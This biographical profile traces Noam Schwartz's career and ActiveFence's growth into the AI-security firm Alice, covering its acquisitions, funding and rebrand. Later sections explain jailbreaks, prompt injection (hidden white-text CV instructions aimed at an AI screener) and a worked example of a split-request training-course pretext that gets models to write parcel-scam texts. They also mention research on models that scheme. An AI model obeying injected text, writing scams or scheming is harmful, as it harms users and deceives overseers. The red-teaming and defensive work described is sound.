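# Noam Schwartz, co-founder and CEO of ActiveFence (now Alice)

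## What did Noam Schwartz do before ActiveFence, and why start it?

Noam Schwartz is an Israeli entrepreneur and the co-founder and chief executive of Alice, which was called ActiveFence until January 2026. Alice attacks AI models with their owners' consent to find out where they fail, and sells filters that check the inputs and outputs of models in use. Its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026). The company began in 2018 in an older field, protecting users of consumer websites and apps.

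### Trust and safety

People in that line of work call it "trust and safety". According to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the phrase covers the teams at internet companies who protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences. It came into use between 1999 and 2010. eBay adopted it early, using "trust" to mean users' trust in one another and in the company, and "safety" to mean keeping users from harm. The first teams dealt mostly with fraud, phishing, spam and malware. Social media then arrived in the mid-2000s and brought a large volume of user-generated content, which is anything users post or send, such as text, images, video, files and chat.

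TSPA's *What Is Content Moderation?* defines content moderation as the review of user-generated content against a platform's own rules, by people, software or both. Moderators also look at behavior, since a user who sends unpleasant messages to many strangers may break the rules even if each message alone looks minor. Besides deleting a post, a platform can label it, show it to fewer people, cut off the money it earns, suspend or ban the account, or refer the matter to the police.

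Schwartz says all this is as old as the internet. The remark comes from Garbo's *The Business of Trust and Safety with Noam Schwartz*, an undated podcast interview with Kathryn Kosmides, founder of the background-check service Garbo. The interview is his fullest account of the years before ActiveFence. The transcript is rough and renders Section 230, an American law on platforms' liability, as "the Sexual Assault Section 230", so its exact wording isn't fully reliable.

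Site owners and chat-room administrators were deleting posts and blocking spammers decades ago, but almost no technology company had a team for this work before the early 2000s, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. Schwartz describes what followed mostly as a problem of volume. Staff at early web directories such as AltaVista checked and removed bad links by hand. Companies then added keyword filters, simple statistical classifiers (programs that sort text into categories by the words in it) and image detection, but still had to keep hiring. Software built for one platform also could not easily be used on another, because companies had different rules on matters such as nudity.

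Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post and leaves them free to moderate it. A European directive of 2000 exempts hosting services from liability if they remove illegal material quickly once they know of it. Rules like these give hosts more reason to act on complaints than to look for harmful material before anyone complains. Schwartz encountered this practice of waiting for complaints in 2015.

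### Military intelligence and a phone company

Schwartz started out in the Israeli military. The version of the official biography on the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) site, *Noam Schwartz*, gives the job as "intelligence officer" in research and counter-terrorism. In the podcast, Schwartz describes having been a counter-terrorism intelligence analyst. Both can be true, since an analyst can be an "intelligence officer" either by commissioned rank or by type of work. Neither description includes a rank, a unit or dates.

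ActiveFence's *Noam Schwartz*, a second copy of the biography, matches the first almost word for word, so it adds no independent confirmation. AI Accelerator Institute's *Noam Schwartz*, a speaker profile for a June 2026 event, omits the military service and instead mentions expertise in AI, security and data science.

After the army, Schwartz worked as a trust-and-safety analyst at what he calls a big phone company. He says this was in 2008 and that he first heard the term "trust and safety" there. He told Garbo little about the work itself, except that the tools and routines he knew from it had barely changed seven years later.

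The phone company may have been Nokia, which the business directory The Org lists among Schwartz's former employers. The entry is weak evidence, though, and gives no dates or job title. It also mentions guest lectures at the Wharton School on online data analysis and research methods, and a position at a start-up named Moolta. Startupim's *Moolta* describes the start-up as a Tel Aviv platform, dating from 2011, where people raised money for charity by performing dares on video. It was inactive by December 2013. If Schwartz did work there, it gave him an early look at a business that depended entirely on what its users uploaded. His official biography does not mention Nokia, Moolta or Wharton.

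It does include two degrees from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, a bachelor's in law and an MBA, again without years. The directory lists the same degrees.

### TapDog and SimilarWeb

The record is firmer for TapDog, a start-up that Schwartz founded and ran as chief executive. TapDog sold competitive intelligence, which is information a business can gather about its rivals from the outside. According to Globes' *SimilarWeb buys start-up TapDog* (2014), its engine was meant to imitate a human analyst: it collected information from websites, formed hypotheses about what a company was doing, drew conclusions and presented them graphically. TapDog emphasized understanding how each source behaves and correcting for its bias. For example, if a traffic counter always overestimated visits to news sites, a good analyst would lower its figures before comparing them with other data. This is all the company's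 account of its own product, and it doesn't include any measure of how often the engine's conclusions were right.

In 2013, TapDog joined the fifth intake of UpWest Labs, a Silicon Valley accelerator for Israeli start-ups, and the founders lived and worked together in a house in Palo Alto. According to UpWest Labs (2012), the accelerator was founded in January 2012 and offered a three-month program of mentoring with a small seed investment. In its pitch in VentureBeat's *UpWest Labs launches its fifth batch of Israeli startups*, TapDog promised a tool that needed no special training and put the market for competitive intelligence at $30 billion. It also used Schwartz's army work as a selling point, advertising a team with experience in "both business and government intelligence agencies".

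The business was in trouble early on, as Schwartz recounted a decade later in CTech's *A CEO has to be a doctor, politician, parent, and economic advisor*, a June 2024 conversation for young founders. The business model only worked if the product was very expensive, and its intended customers could not afford it. About a year in, an investor who was also a mentor challenged every assumption behind the company. Schwartz felt "devastated", but the team made fundamental changes and later sold the business.

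He did not name the company in that conversation, but he almost certainly meant TapDog, the only one in his official biography that ended in a sale. The dates don't quite match, though. Schwartz spoke of 2012, while the buyer gives 2013 as the founding year. Globes reported that TapDog was less than a year old when it was sold, which leaves hardly any time for a crisis after twelve months and then a recovery. Perhaps the work began well before the company formally existed, or perhaps the story became neater as he retold it.

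The buyer was SimilarWeb, an Israeli company that estimates how much traffic websites get, where their visitors come from and which links and search terms bring them in. TapDog had been using SimilarWeb's data in its reports, which is how the two companies came into contact. SimilarWeb announced the purchase in March 2014, within a month of raising tens of millions of dollars from the South African media group Naspers. It paid a few million dollars in cash and shares for TapDog, which had raised about $500,000, some of it from the angel investor Gigi Levy.

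This was an acqui-hire, a purchase made to get the staff. TapDog's five founders and employees moved to SimilarWeb, and the service and website shut down. SimilarWeb's chief executive, Or Offer, talked about finding "five amazing guys" who shared a passion for its product. The 2014 report describes a small sale of a young company, at a price well above what investors had put in. It is a better guide than *TapDog Acquisition*, a current page that reads like sales copy, where Similarweb claims that "TapDog data" gives customers more accurate figures. That claim is hard to reconcile with SimilarWeb closing the product when it bought the company.

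Schwartz stayed on as vice-president of business and corporate development. His official biography doesn't date this job either. SimilarWeb was growing fast at the time, from 70 employees to nearly 200 in the twelve months to July 2015, according to Offer in The Next Web's *Web and apps tracker SimilarWeb snaps up Swayy for content discovery* (2015).

### The folder

Schwartz traces ActiveFence back to a discovery he made in 2015. He told Garbo that in July of that year he was checking, one at a time, the results of text classifiers he had run on libraries of publicly shared files to understand what the files contained. One result led to a folder on a very large cloud company's service that held gigabytes of child sexual abuse material.

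Schwartz immediately wrote to the company's chief executive, whom he knew from his time in Silicon Valley. The executive replied within about five minutes, thanked him, said the company was removing the folder, and copied in its trust-and-safety team. Schwartz says this was only the second time he had come across the term "trust and safety".

The conversation that followed stayed with him. By his account, the team could do little beyond responding to reports like his. It had no way to search for harmful material before anyone complained, and it gave privacy as the reason. That is plausible, since people who store files online do not expect the host to read them, but it is less convincing for this folder, which was open enough for an outsider with a classifier to find. Automatic filters had also existed for years, by Schwartz's own history of the field, so he is describing one company that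 was not using them, at least not where he was looking. None of these accounts includes the company's side.

The Israeli newspaper Globes published a shorter version in December 2021. In *#10 ActiveFence*, Schwartz found the folder while mapping public Dropbox pages to find the internet's most popular links. The article names Dropbox, whereas the podcast refers only to "one of the biggest cloud companies in the world". The article omits the classifiers, the email and the five-minute reply.

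The two accounts are reasonably compatible. They give the same year and the same discovery, and someone who wanted to know which shared links were popular, and what was behind them, would plausibly collect the pages first and then run a classifier over them. That work is also close to SimilarWeb's business. But both accounts come from Schwartz, so their agreement shows little more than that he tells the story consistently. The argument for starting a new company depends on the exchange with the chief executive, for which the podcast is the only source.

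Schwartz says in the podcast that he was just selling his previous company and starting a new position around the time of the discovery, but the sale had gone through sixteen months earlier. Globes reported it on 20 March 2014, and SimilarWeb's own page gives the same day. Globes' *Digital measurement co SimilarWeb raises $15m* also dates it to March. SimilarWeb did buy a start-up in July 2015, but that was Swayy, a content-discovery company founded by four other people, and The Next Web's report on that deal mentioned that TapDog had joined in March of the previous year. Schwartz may have confused two periods, or the transcript may have garbled a sentence about something else. The error doesn't undermine the account of the folder, but it suggests that dates which come only from Schwartz, such as 2008 for the phone company, are approximate.

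### From 2015 to a company

Schwartz did not start a company that summer. He told Garbo he was shocked, but it "wasn't my issue", and he had a decent job. Public events in 2016 and 2017 changed his mind. In 2016 a disinformation campaign, which he does not name, was getting results. In 2017, he said, the Islamic State and al-Qaeda were "bombarding" social media companies with propaganda.

At this point in the transcript, "they" had had enough and felt it was time to act, but it is unclear whether "they" means the platforms or the people who went on to found ActiveFence. Schwartz may have meant that the platforms were at last ready to pay for help, which would have mattered a lot to a founder whose previous product had begun with buyers who could not afford it. Or he may have been describing a moral decision by the founders. He gives the moral reason in the company's July 2021 funding announcement,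 MarTech Series' *ActiveFence Announces $100 Million in Funding to Keep the Internet Safe*, where he says he went into the business "to make a difference".

The founders' explanation to Globes is consistent with both. They could not tell whether the internet companies were failing to stop such material or not really trying, and Schwartz thought the people there were excellent and needed help. He started the new company with colleagues from earlier companies. One of them, Iftach Orr, had followed much the same route, through an Israeli military intelligence unit and then a vice-presidency at SimilarWeb, according to FOSI's *Iftach Orr*. By then the platforms were dealing with organized terrorist groups and disinformation campaigns that kept coming back, a much bigger problem than a single folder that a moderator could delete on request.

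## How did ActiveFence grow between 2018 and 2025?

Of ActiveFence's four founders, Schwartz became chief executive, Iftach Orr chief technology officer, Alon Porat chief product officer and Eyal Dykan president, according to Orbach (2021) in the Israeli business daily Calcalist (*ActiveFence announces arrival with $100 million in funding*). All four were still with the company in August 2026, though Porat had become chief customer officer, according to Ynet's *Israeli-founded Alice raises $140M to stop AI from going rogue*.

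The company avoided publicity for its first three years. It emerged from stealth in July 2021, according to NoCamels, an Israeli technology news site. There is therefore little public information about 2018 to 2020, and most of the information below about the early business dates from 2021.

### Three layers

By then ActiveFence was selling a way to find harmful material before anyone complained, which the cloud company in Schwartz's 2015 story had lacked. In its December 2021 profile, Globes described a product with three layers.

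The first was software for running a platform's moderation policy. Trust-and-safety teams used it to decide what was acceptable on their service and to deploy tools to block everything else. Letting each client manage its own policy was a reasonable answer to Schwartz's complaint that older moderation software did not transfer easily between platforms.

The second layer was a database of material ActiveFence already held, which it compared with content from outside to make identification faster. Globes didn't explain the matching technique, but once somebody has identified a video as terrorist propaganda, software that recognizes a copy doesn't have to judge it afresh. The third layer was a set of services that helped clients understand what was happening and spot trends. Human researchers presumably mattered most here, because a new slogan or scam won't match anything in a database.

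The system checked content as it was published. It could then act automatically or leave the decision to the client's moderators.

ActiveFence also searched outside its clients' platforms. ActiveFence (2021) claimed to scan over three million sources of "malicious chatter" in every language, looking for where people planned and shared things before they reached a client's service. By 2023 the company claimed to cover 100 languages. Searching elsewhere partly avoided the privacy objection that the cloud company had raised with Schwartz, since ActiveFence could learn about a group without going through files that a client's users had stored. The company called some of its sources "hidden" and did not explain how its staff got into them. The 2021 accounts also don't include error rates for harmful posts the system missed or harmless ones it flagged.

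### The $100 million

ActiveFence announced $100 million in funding from two rounds on 27 July 2021. The venture capital firms CRV and Highland Europe led the Series B, and Grove Ventures and Norwest Venture Partners had led an earlier, previously unannounced Series A. Other investors included Vintage Investment Partners and Resolute Ventures. Orbach put the Series B at $80 million, which would leave about $20 million for the Series A, but ActiveFence did not publish a split.

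ActiveFence did not publish a valuation either. The headline on Orbach's report gives "over $500 million" as fact, but in the text Orbach wrote that the company had not revealed its valuation and that "it is believed to be" above that figure, without saying who believed it. The Next Web's *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (2026) confirms that the company did not disclose the 2021 valuation. The $500 million is best treated as a press estimate of unknown origin.

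The published total remained $100 million for years afterwards. ActiveFence repeated it in March 2023, and CTech, Calcalist's English edition, still used it in March 2025. *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*, published by Globes in August 2026, gives a total of $280 million, including $140 million raised that month, so the company must have raised $140 million before then. The extra $40 million has no public explanation. ActiveFence may have raised another round without announcing it, as it had done once before, or the older totals may have been incomplete.

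In 2021 the company planned to spend the money on product development and faster international growth. Globes reported that December that its staff had grown from 60 to 220, but didn't say when it had 60 employees. Annual revenue growth had risen from 100% to 300% during the pandemic, and revenue was tens of millions of dollars a year. ActiveFence was not yet profitable.

ActiveFence had several dozen clients, including games companies, cloud hosts, social networks, dating sites and marketplaces. NoCamels also listed government agencies, which the company's own announcement does not mention. Unlike TapDog, ActiveFence had found customers who could pay for an expensive product. Dividing its revenue by the number of clients suggests that the average client paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Schwartz said at the time that even "tiny, super niche platforms have risks", but few tiny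 platforms could have afforded that price.

When Globes asked about the company's future, Schwartz said, "We're not interested in an acquisition, merger, or public offering ..." Venture capital funds usually get their money back through a sale or a public offering, so his investors probably did not expect that position to be permanent.

He was presumably talking about selling ActiveFence, because the company soon prepared to buy other companies. According to *ActiveFence*, CTech's index of its coverage of the company, ActiveFence appointed Itai Brezis executive vice-president of corporate development and strategy three weeks after the profile appeared. Brezis had been vice-president of strategy at the software company NICE. Corporate development normally includes acquisitions, and Schwartz had held a job with a similar title at SimilarWeb. ActiveFence announced the first of two acquisitions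 fourteen months after appointing Brezis.

### Rewire

The first was Rewire, a London start-up. ActiveFence announced the deal on 8 March 2023. Two researchers, Bertie Vidgen and Paul Röttger, had founded Rewire in 2021 after working at Oxford and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for data science and AI. Rewire built AI models that detect harmful text. According to ActiveFence (2023), Rewire's models covered insults, hate speech, profanity, violence, sexually explicit language, and content about suicide and self-harm.

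ActiveFence was most interested in how Rewire trained these models. A text classifier normally learns from many examples that people have labeled by hand, which is slow and expensive. Rewire used fewer examples through a method called adversarial data generation. It trained a model, generated text meant to defeat it, retrained the model on that text, and repeated the cycle as needed. For example, a model that treats a particular slur as proof of hate speech will probably miss a hateful message that avoids the slur, and it may flag a victim who quotes it. A few dozen examples of each kind could teach the model more than thousands of easy ones. The approach resembles what ActiveFence later sold to AI companies, which also starts with a deliberate attempt to make a model fail.

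Rewire's models had helped to detect sexist content and had flagged harmful customer feedback. A German nonprofit had also monitored antisemitic messages on German Telegram channels with Rewire's help. ActiveFence did not name the nonprofit or any other client. It called the models' performance "best-in-class" without publishing a test result.

ActiveFence bought Rewire to improve its existing text models. Schwartz explained that "your defense is only as good as your AI models", and said he expected Rewire's datasets to make new models more accurate and quicker to build. Vidgen looked forward to using Rewire's models for the more than three billion people whom ActiveFence claimed to protect. That number presumably counts everyone who uses its clients' platforms, so it doesn't measure how much harm the company prevented. The parties did not disclose the price, according to MergerLinks (2023),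 a database of deals.

### Spectrum Labs

ActiveFence bought a second, more established company, Spectrum Labs, on 7 September 2023. Spectrum Labs was based in San Francisco, according to Mergr's *ActiveFence Acquires Spectrum Labs*, and also used AI to moderate text.

ActiveFence bought Spectrum Labs, although the two companies' statements use phrases like "joining forces" and "partnership", which could suggest a merger of equals. super{set} (2023), an early backer of Spectrum Labs, announced the deal as an acquisition by ActiveFence. The press release now on the buyer's website, Alice's *ActiveFence Continues Expansion with Spectrum Labs Acquisition* (2023), calls the buyer "Alice, formerly ActiveFence". The company did not take that name until more than two years after the deal, so somebody must have edited the text later.

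Spectrum Labs sold an alternative to keyword filters and large teams of moderators. One of its investors argued in Intel Capital's *The Technology Trailblazing Trust & Safety* that both could leave a platform swamped with costly manual work. Spectrum called its method "contextual AI". The general idea is that the same words can be harmless in one setting and threatening in another, a difference keyword filters can't detect. For example, "I'm going to kill you" is routine in a shooting game but alarming on a dating app.

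By January 2022 the platform could recognize more than 40 kinds of toxic behavior, including hate speech, violent extremism and child sexual abuse material, in over 30 languages, according to Intel Capital (2022). It also automated parts of moderators' work and produced reports for clients. More than 20 companies used it, including the dating services Grindr and The Meet Group, the fan site Fandom, and Riot Games, which publishes League of Legends. Scott Gelb, Riot's president of games, credited the platform with helping to classify more than 200 million lines of disruptive text in 2021.

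Gelb's figure shows that a large company relied on the software, but not how many of those lines the software classified correctly. Spectrum itself advertised a 50% cut in moderation costs and a tenfold increase in detection of brand-damaging content, without describing how it had measured either.

In January 2022, Spectrum raised $32 million in a round led by Intel Capital and said it would expand beyond moderation into software for human resources, sales, customer service and brand safety. ActiveFence acquired it less than twenty months later. Neither company disclosed the price, so there is no way to know whether Spectrum's investors made or lost money.

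In *Joining Forces* (2023), ActiveFence said it would put Spectrum's models alongside its own in ActiveOS, its moderation platform, and that together they would automatically cover "30% more abuse areas". It did not list the areas or say what the 30% was measured against. The acquisition also gave ActiveFence a strong position in games, dating and marketplaces, and #TSCollective, a professional community for trust-and-safety staff. The community had more than 850 members, according to Whitelaw (2023) in *UK safety bill "not technically feasible", ActiveFence acquires rival*, an issue of the newsletter Everything in Moderation.

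ActiveFence called the deal the largest merger or acquisition in the trust-and-safety industry, but the price wasn't disclosed, so nobody outside the two companies could check the claim.

### Fewer vendors, or more?

Whether the purchase reduced competition depends partly on how much the two companies overlapped. Spectrum's chief executive, Justin Davis, called their approaches "complementary", while Whitelaw called Spectrum a "rival" in a headline. Both were partly right. ActiveFence's investigations of extremists and fraudsters elsewhere on the web had no obvious counterpart at Spectrum. But the two companies sold much the same automated text moderation, so the purchase left platforms with one fewer independent supplier of that service. ActiveFence had strengthened its own version only six months earlier by buying Rewire.

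Whitelaw expected more of this, and thought other small vendors might find "new homes" within 12 to 18 months. The newsletter also quoted TechCrunch's Ingrid Lunden, who saw the deal as a classic step in "a maturing market". Both followed the industry and their readings are sensible, but these are brief comments from the week of the announcement, not studies of what happened to prices or choice.

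ActiveFence also faced pressure from competitors. In 2021 Globes described competitors at every level of its business, from specialized search tools to the consulting giant Accenture, which Meta had approached about monitoring content in languages other than English. Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* describes a wave of new vendors that tried to supply the underlying infrastructure rather than compete directly with established outsourcing firms and AI developers in classifying content. People who had worked in the field connected the rise of vendors with the layoffs at technology companies in 2022 and 2023, although some experienced staff had begun leaving large platforms for vendors and start-ups before then.

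ActiveFence pitched to the same market, arguing in *Joining Forces* that trust-and-safety teams faced more regulation and tighter budgets, and should be able to buy their tools instead of building them in-house. A single supplier would have been convenient for a platform that had just cut its own team, but a client that runs its policies, detection and investigations through one company will find it hard to leave. Large outsourcers and new start-ups were also in the market, so the deal probably reduced the choice of specialist text-moderation companies more than it limited competition across the industry.

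### The 2025 layoffs

In March 2025, ActiveFence laid off 22 people, or 7% of its workforce, about half of them in Israel, according to CTech's *Cyber startup ActiveFence cuts 7% of workforce*.

Those two figures imply a staff of about 310 before the cuts. ActiveFence had reported "over 300" in March 2023, before it bought Spectrum Labs, so headcount had barely changed in two years despite the acquisition. It had more than tripled in the period to December 2021. Revenue may still have grown, but the company published no figures that would show it.

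ActiveFence said that, "like every other company in the market", it was constantly working to streamline and improve its operations, and had made the difficult decision to part with a small number of employees. It did not say which teams had lost people, or whether any of the jobs duplicated work that had come with Rewire or Spectrum Labs. It was still hiring for other positions around the world.

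## How did ActiveFence become Alice, and where does Schwartz stand now?

ActiveFence had been working on generative AI for more than two years when it cut 22 jobs in March 2025. Its first client in that field was Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. According to The Next Web, Schwartz told Calcalist that the work began in 2022, before ChatGPT became popular, and convinced the company that its data mattered to model safety.

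Globes connects the change with the launch of ChatGPT late that year. Cohere was probably an early customer, and ChatGPT probably created the market. According to Globes, criminals began using AI tools to produce more fraud, phishing messages and misleading content. Meanwhile, model developers needed a systematic way to find out how people could misuse their models. ActiveFence had spent four years studying the criminals and could sell what it had learned to the developers.

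A developer can guess only part of what it needs to test. Anyone can write down that a chatbot shouldn't help with fraud, but knowing which pretexts fraudsters are using this month requires reading their forums. *Why We Became Alice*, a post on the company's blog (Bar, 2026), adds that AI models had been trained on the same malicious content ActiveFence had spent years identifying. Anyone could now generate more of it in seconds, in any language and without skill.

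Existing customers also pulled the company toward AI. Grove Ventures, one of Alice's investors, summarizes Schwartz's January 2026 interview with Calcalist in *Alice Rebrands From ActiveFence to Become Core Safety Layer for AI*. In its account, demand from Amazon, TikTok and ByteDance pushed the company beyond protecting users, and Schwartz said that was "where our revenue started shifting". This reason is less lofty than Bar's but probably stronger, since by 2023 ActiveFence was describing its older customers, the trust-and-safety teams, as short of money.

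### The new name

ActiveFence renamed itself Alice on 14 January 2026. Globes reported that management had decided the old name no longer reflected the business. Alice's *AI Security Reference* says the new name reflects an expanded focus on AI models and on the applications and agents that companies build with them.

Bar gives a more ambitious explanation. "ActiveFence" suggested structure and defense, which suited a time when harm came from outside a product and a company could hope to stop it at the perimeter. Bar argues that in an AI system, risk develops inside the product, from the data it learned from and the way people use it. Bar calls everything the company now wants to protect "communicative tech", meaning any interactive system that lets people connect or create, with each other or with AI. Schwartz also used the phrase, in a statement carried by TechIntelPro's *alice emerges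 as safety layer for ai and social platforms*. The term includes dating apps, online games and chatbots, so the new description still fits the company's old customers. The company says it still protects users of Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon.

The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the company uses the same theme to name its data and products. Rabbit Hole is its proprietary collection of harmful content and attack patterns, gathered from real online activity. Its AI products are WonderBuild, which tests systems before launch; WonderFence, which checks live conversations; and WonderCheck, which monitors how a system changes over time.

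### Before and after release

Alice's work for AI labs starts before they release a model. Its researchers "red-team" the model, which means attacking it with the lab's consent to find its failures.

One kind of failure is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid. A user might ask for a forbidden text as dialogue in a novel. Another kind is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its own user or owner. A job applicant could use white text on a CV's white background to tell the employer's AI screening tool to rank the applicant first, and the recruiter wouldn't see it.

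The researchers also give models "agentic tasks", which require them to act as well as answer. Ynet attributes the growing need for such tests to AI agents that can browse the internet, retain information and act independently. Tricking such an agent could do more harm than getting a chatbot to write a bad paragraph. An agent with access to a mailbox, for example, could send the contents to a stranger.

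Alice is doing similar work for Lovable, whose software writes applications from plain-language requests. According to Ynet's *Alice, Lovable partner to test AI coding systems for security flaws*, the tests include ambiguous instructions, indirect prompts, and harmful intent hidden in otherwise legitimate exchanges. These are harder to judge than an openly illegal request. For example, a request to copy a bank's login page could come from a phisher or from the bank's own designer.

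Once a model is in use, Alice sells guardrails to the businesses that build on it. A guardrail is a filter or rule that checks what goes into and comes out of an AI system. The lab's built-in safeguards are general, but a business usually has its own requirements. A bank might want its chatbot never to promise a customer a particular mortgage rate, which an AI lab has little reason to forbid. When it announced its latest funding, Alice (2026) explained that customers write their own policies, simulate attacks to look for violations and data leaks, and then monitor inputs and outputs in real time. Despite what Bar wrote about perimeters, a guardrail is still a perimeter around the model, and much of its practical appeal is that a business can change it without retraining anything.

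### One scam, from forum to filter

Eric Levine, a vice-president at the investment firm Apax Digital, describes Alice's method as a loop in which the company builds tests from real-world attacks, uses the tests to tune the guardrails, and adjusts both based on how models behave in use. Rabbit Hole stores the attacks.

Suppose an Alice analyst who follows a fraud forum finds a member boasting about a new way to get chatbots to write scam texts, which tell people a courier is holding their parcel until they pay a small fee. Chatbots refuse to write a scam message, but he says they cooperate when he asks for sample notices for a courier's staff-training course, one sentence at a time. The analyst adds the scam, the pretext and the splitting of the request to Rabbit Hole.

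Some weeks later, a lab asks Alice to test an unreleased model. Alice's researchers turn the trick into a few hundred prompts. They replace the courier with a tax office, translate the request into other languages and vary the number of messages. The model refuses nearly every direct request, but it writes the scam in 40% of the conversations that use the training-course pretext. It has been evaluating each sentence separately, not the request as a whole. The lab can use the failed conversations to retrain the model before release.

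A marketing company has built a product on an older model with the same weakness, and uses one of Alice's guardrails. Alice updates the guardrail to read each conversation as a whole and block messages that combine a supposed delivery problem, a demand for payment and a link. Alice also has to test the new rule on honest requests, because real couriers send customs notices and a guardrail that blocked them all would be useless to the customer. A week later, the guardrail flags a request for a telephone script instead of a text message. An analyst confirms that it is the same scam and adds the variant to Rabbit Hole for the next test.

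ActiveFence acquired a version of this cycle when it bought Rewire in 2023. Alice claims to add a supply of ideas from real attackers.

"You can't defend against something you've never seen," Schwartz said in the August 2026 announcement. By the same reasoning, an archive of past attacks offers little protection against a wholly new one. Globes makes the more modest claim that researchers use Rabbit Hole to test systems against known methods and identify new versions of them. That is believable for fraud and propaganda, where people reuse old tricks. The archive should be less help with failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent that goes beyond its instructions while trying to finish a job.

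Alice also calls Rabbit Hole the largest dataset of its kind in the world, but its announcement doesn't include a size to compare with other collections.

### The 2026 funding

On 25 August 2026, Alice announced a $140 million funding round led by Apax Digital, which is taking a board seat. The new investors included Samsung, Maj Invest, MoreTech, Phoenix Financial and SentinelOne, a publicly traded cybersecurity company that sells to many of the same buyers as Alice. Earlier investors such as CRV, Highland Europe and Grove Ventures also took part. The Next Web reported that Alice's press release left out Samsung and SentinelOne, but the version on Alice's website names both. The company may have issued more than one version or edited the text later.

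Schwartz had told Calcalist in January that the company did not need more money and said, "We feel we are too big to be acquired today." Raising the round was still consistent with not needing money, since companies often get better terms when they can turn investors down. Alice plans to spend the money on its AI platform, a larger team for Rabbit Hole, and sales to labs and other businesses.

The company did not publish a valuation, and the press figures differ:

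- Schwartz told Bloomberg that the round valued Alice at close to $1 billion, according to The Next Web.
- Globes put it at $800 million, citing unnamed sources.
- Calcalist put it at $700 million to $800 million, a range that also appears in the headline on CTech.

These reports may all describe the same deal. Investors can value a company before or after adding their own money, and a valuation of $800 million before this round would become $940 million after it. None of the reports specifies which valuation it used, so this is a guess, but it would explain most of the gap. On those numbers, the investors bought about 15% of Alice. Even at $1 billion, the company's value has at most roughly doubled since 2021, when Orbach reported a valuation believed to be above $500 million.

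The unexplained $40 million in Alice's $280 million funding total seems to date from between March 2025 and January 2026. CTech reported a total of approximately $100 million in March 2025, and the interview summary from Grove Ventures put it at $140 million in January 2026.

ActiveFence may therefore have raised the money privately in the ten months after its layoffs, or it may have raised it earlier and CTech was repeating the 2021 total. Grove should know how much the company has raised, so the $140 million figure is probably right.

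### How big is Alice?

The company's own figures show how it grew between January and August 2026. The January column comes from Grove's summary of the interview with Schwartz. The August column comes from Alice's announcement, except for the staff count, which Globes reported without giving a source.

| Measure | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 350 | About 400 |
| AI security researchers | Not given | More than 150 |
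| Leading AI clients | 7 of 10 leading models | 8 of 10 leading labs |
| People protected | Over 3 billion | Over 3 billion |
| Annual recurring revenue | Not given | Approaching $100 million |

The staff count suggests a recovery. ActiveFence had about 290 people after the 2025 layoffs, so it grew by more than a third in seventeen months. The figure of three billion people has not changed since March 2023.

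Alice has substantial annual recurring revenue, which is the yearly value of its current subscription contracts, and the reported valuations are seven to ten times that revenue. Alice also says its AI business has grown by more than 500% in two years, to over six times its earlier size. Without a starting figure, it is unclear whether that business brings in most of the company's revenue or a small part of it. The claim would fit growth from $3 million to $18 million or from $12 million to $72 million.

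The counts of seven leading models and eight leading labs measure different things, since a lab can have several models, though the change may mean one new client. Alice does not list the ten labs it means. Besides Anthropic, Google and Cohere, the customers and partners named in Grove's summary include Nvidia, Amazon and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

Schwartz is still chief executive. By late October CTech had reported no further funding, sale or change of leadership at the company.

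### What outsiders can check

The best outside evidence for Alice's work is that well-known companies pay for it. Some also discuss it publicly. Alejandra Arreola Ruiz, who leads trust, safety and policy at Lovable, wrote on the company's blog that working with Alice would let Lovable simulate real-world misuse and strengthen protections for users. Her post is a client's confirmation that the work exists, but she wrote it at the start of the partnership, so it can't show whether the tests found anything.

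Schwartz declined to tell Bloomberg which models Alice has tested, citing confidentiality. That is normal for a security supplier, and publishing a working jailbreak before the lab had fixed it would help attackers. But it also means that outsiders can't see what Alice found in a particular model or check whether the lab fixed it. Schwartz told Globes that his teams had spent years "finding failures before deployment". The labs could publish how many failures Alice reported and how many remained at release, which would support his claim without revealing any attack.

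Some other evaluators publish their findings on named models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has published reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research has published tests of whether the two companies' models will scheme, meaning pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Outsiders can read and dispute this work, but they can't do that with Alice's private tests for the labs.

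Alice does publish some tests of its own. In November 2026 it released ViSAFE Bench, which ran 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 image-generation models. ViSAFE Bench found that half of all outputs were unsafe and that high refusal rates hid unsafe images. Presumably, a model can look careful because it refuses most requests, even though many of the images it does produce are harmful. Because the prompts were adversarial, the result is not an estimate of how often ordinary users get unsafe images. Alice also sells protection against the problem it measured, and some of its customers make image generators.

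## What does Schwartz argue about online abuse and AI misuse?

Schwartz mainly argues that platforms should look for abuse in the places where abusers plan and trade material, instead of waiting for users to report it. He made this argument before Alice had an AI business.

### Looking before anyone complains

He made the case at greatest length in his podcast interview with Garbo. The interview probably dates from the second half of 2022, since ActiveFence's *Media, News & Awards* lists it between two articles about that year's Brazilian election.

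A report button works only after someone sees a harmful post and objects to it. People who trade child sexual abuse material in a shared folder, like the one Schwartz found in 2015, won't report each other. His own example of catching abuse without a user report was a fraud scheme that ActiveFence sees on a dark-web forum and then catches on a client's platform. He added that user reports can also be wrong, because people sometimes flag posts they merely disagree with.

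Schwartz compared this with cybersecurity, where he said companies once waited for someone to try to break into their servers and now look for attackers before they do damage. He expected trust and safety to develop in the same way, but saw one difference. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company and wait for a fix before publishing, while reporters who find a safety problem often publish first. Schwartz said he had seen abusers share such an article as a guide to a new loophole.

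The comparison is weaker on what counts as an attack. Hardly anyone defends stealing passwords, but people disagree about hate speech and disinformation, and Schwartz noted that platforms disagree even about nudity. Searching early is therefore easiest to justify for plainly illegal material.

He also called the proactive approach "more of a differentiator for ActiveFence" than the force driving the market. He suggested that start-ups begin instead with a basic report button and a founder as the moderator, which he said would take care of most early problems. Shortly afterwards he said proactive detection made such steps "kind of unnecessary", so his advice isn't entirely consistent.

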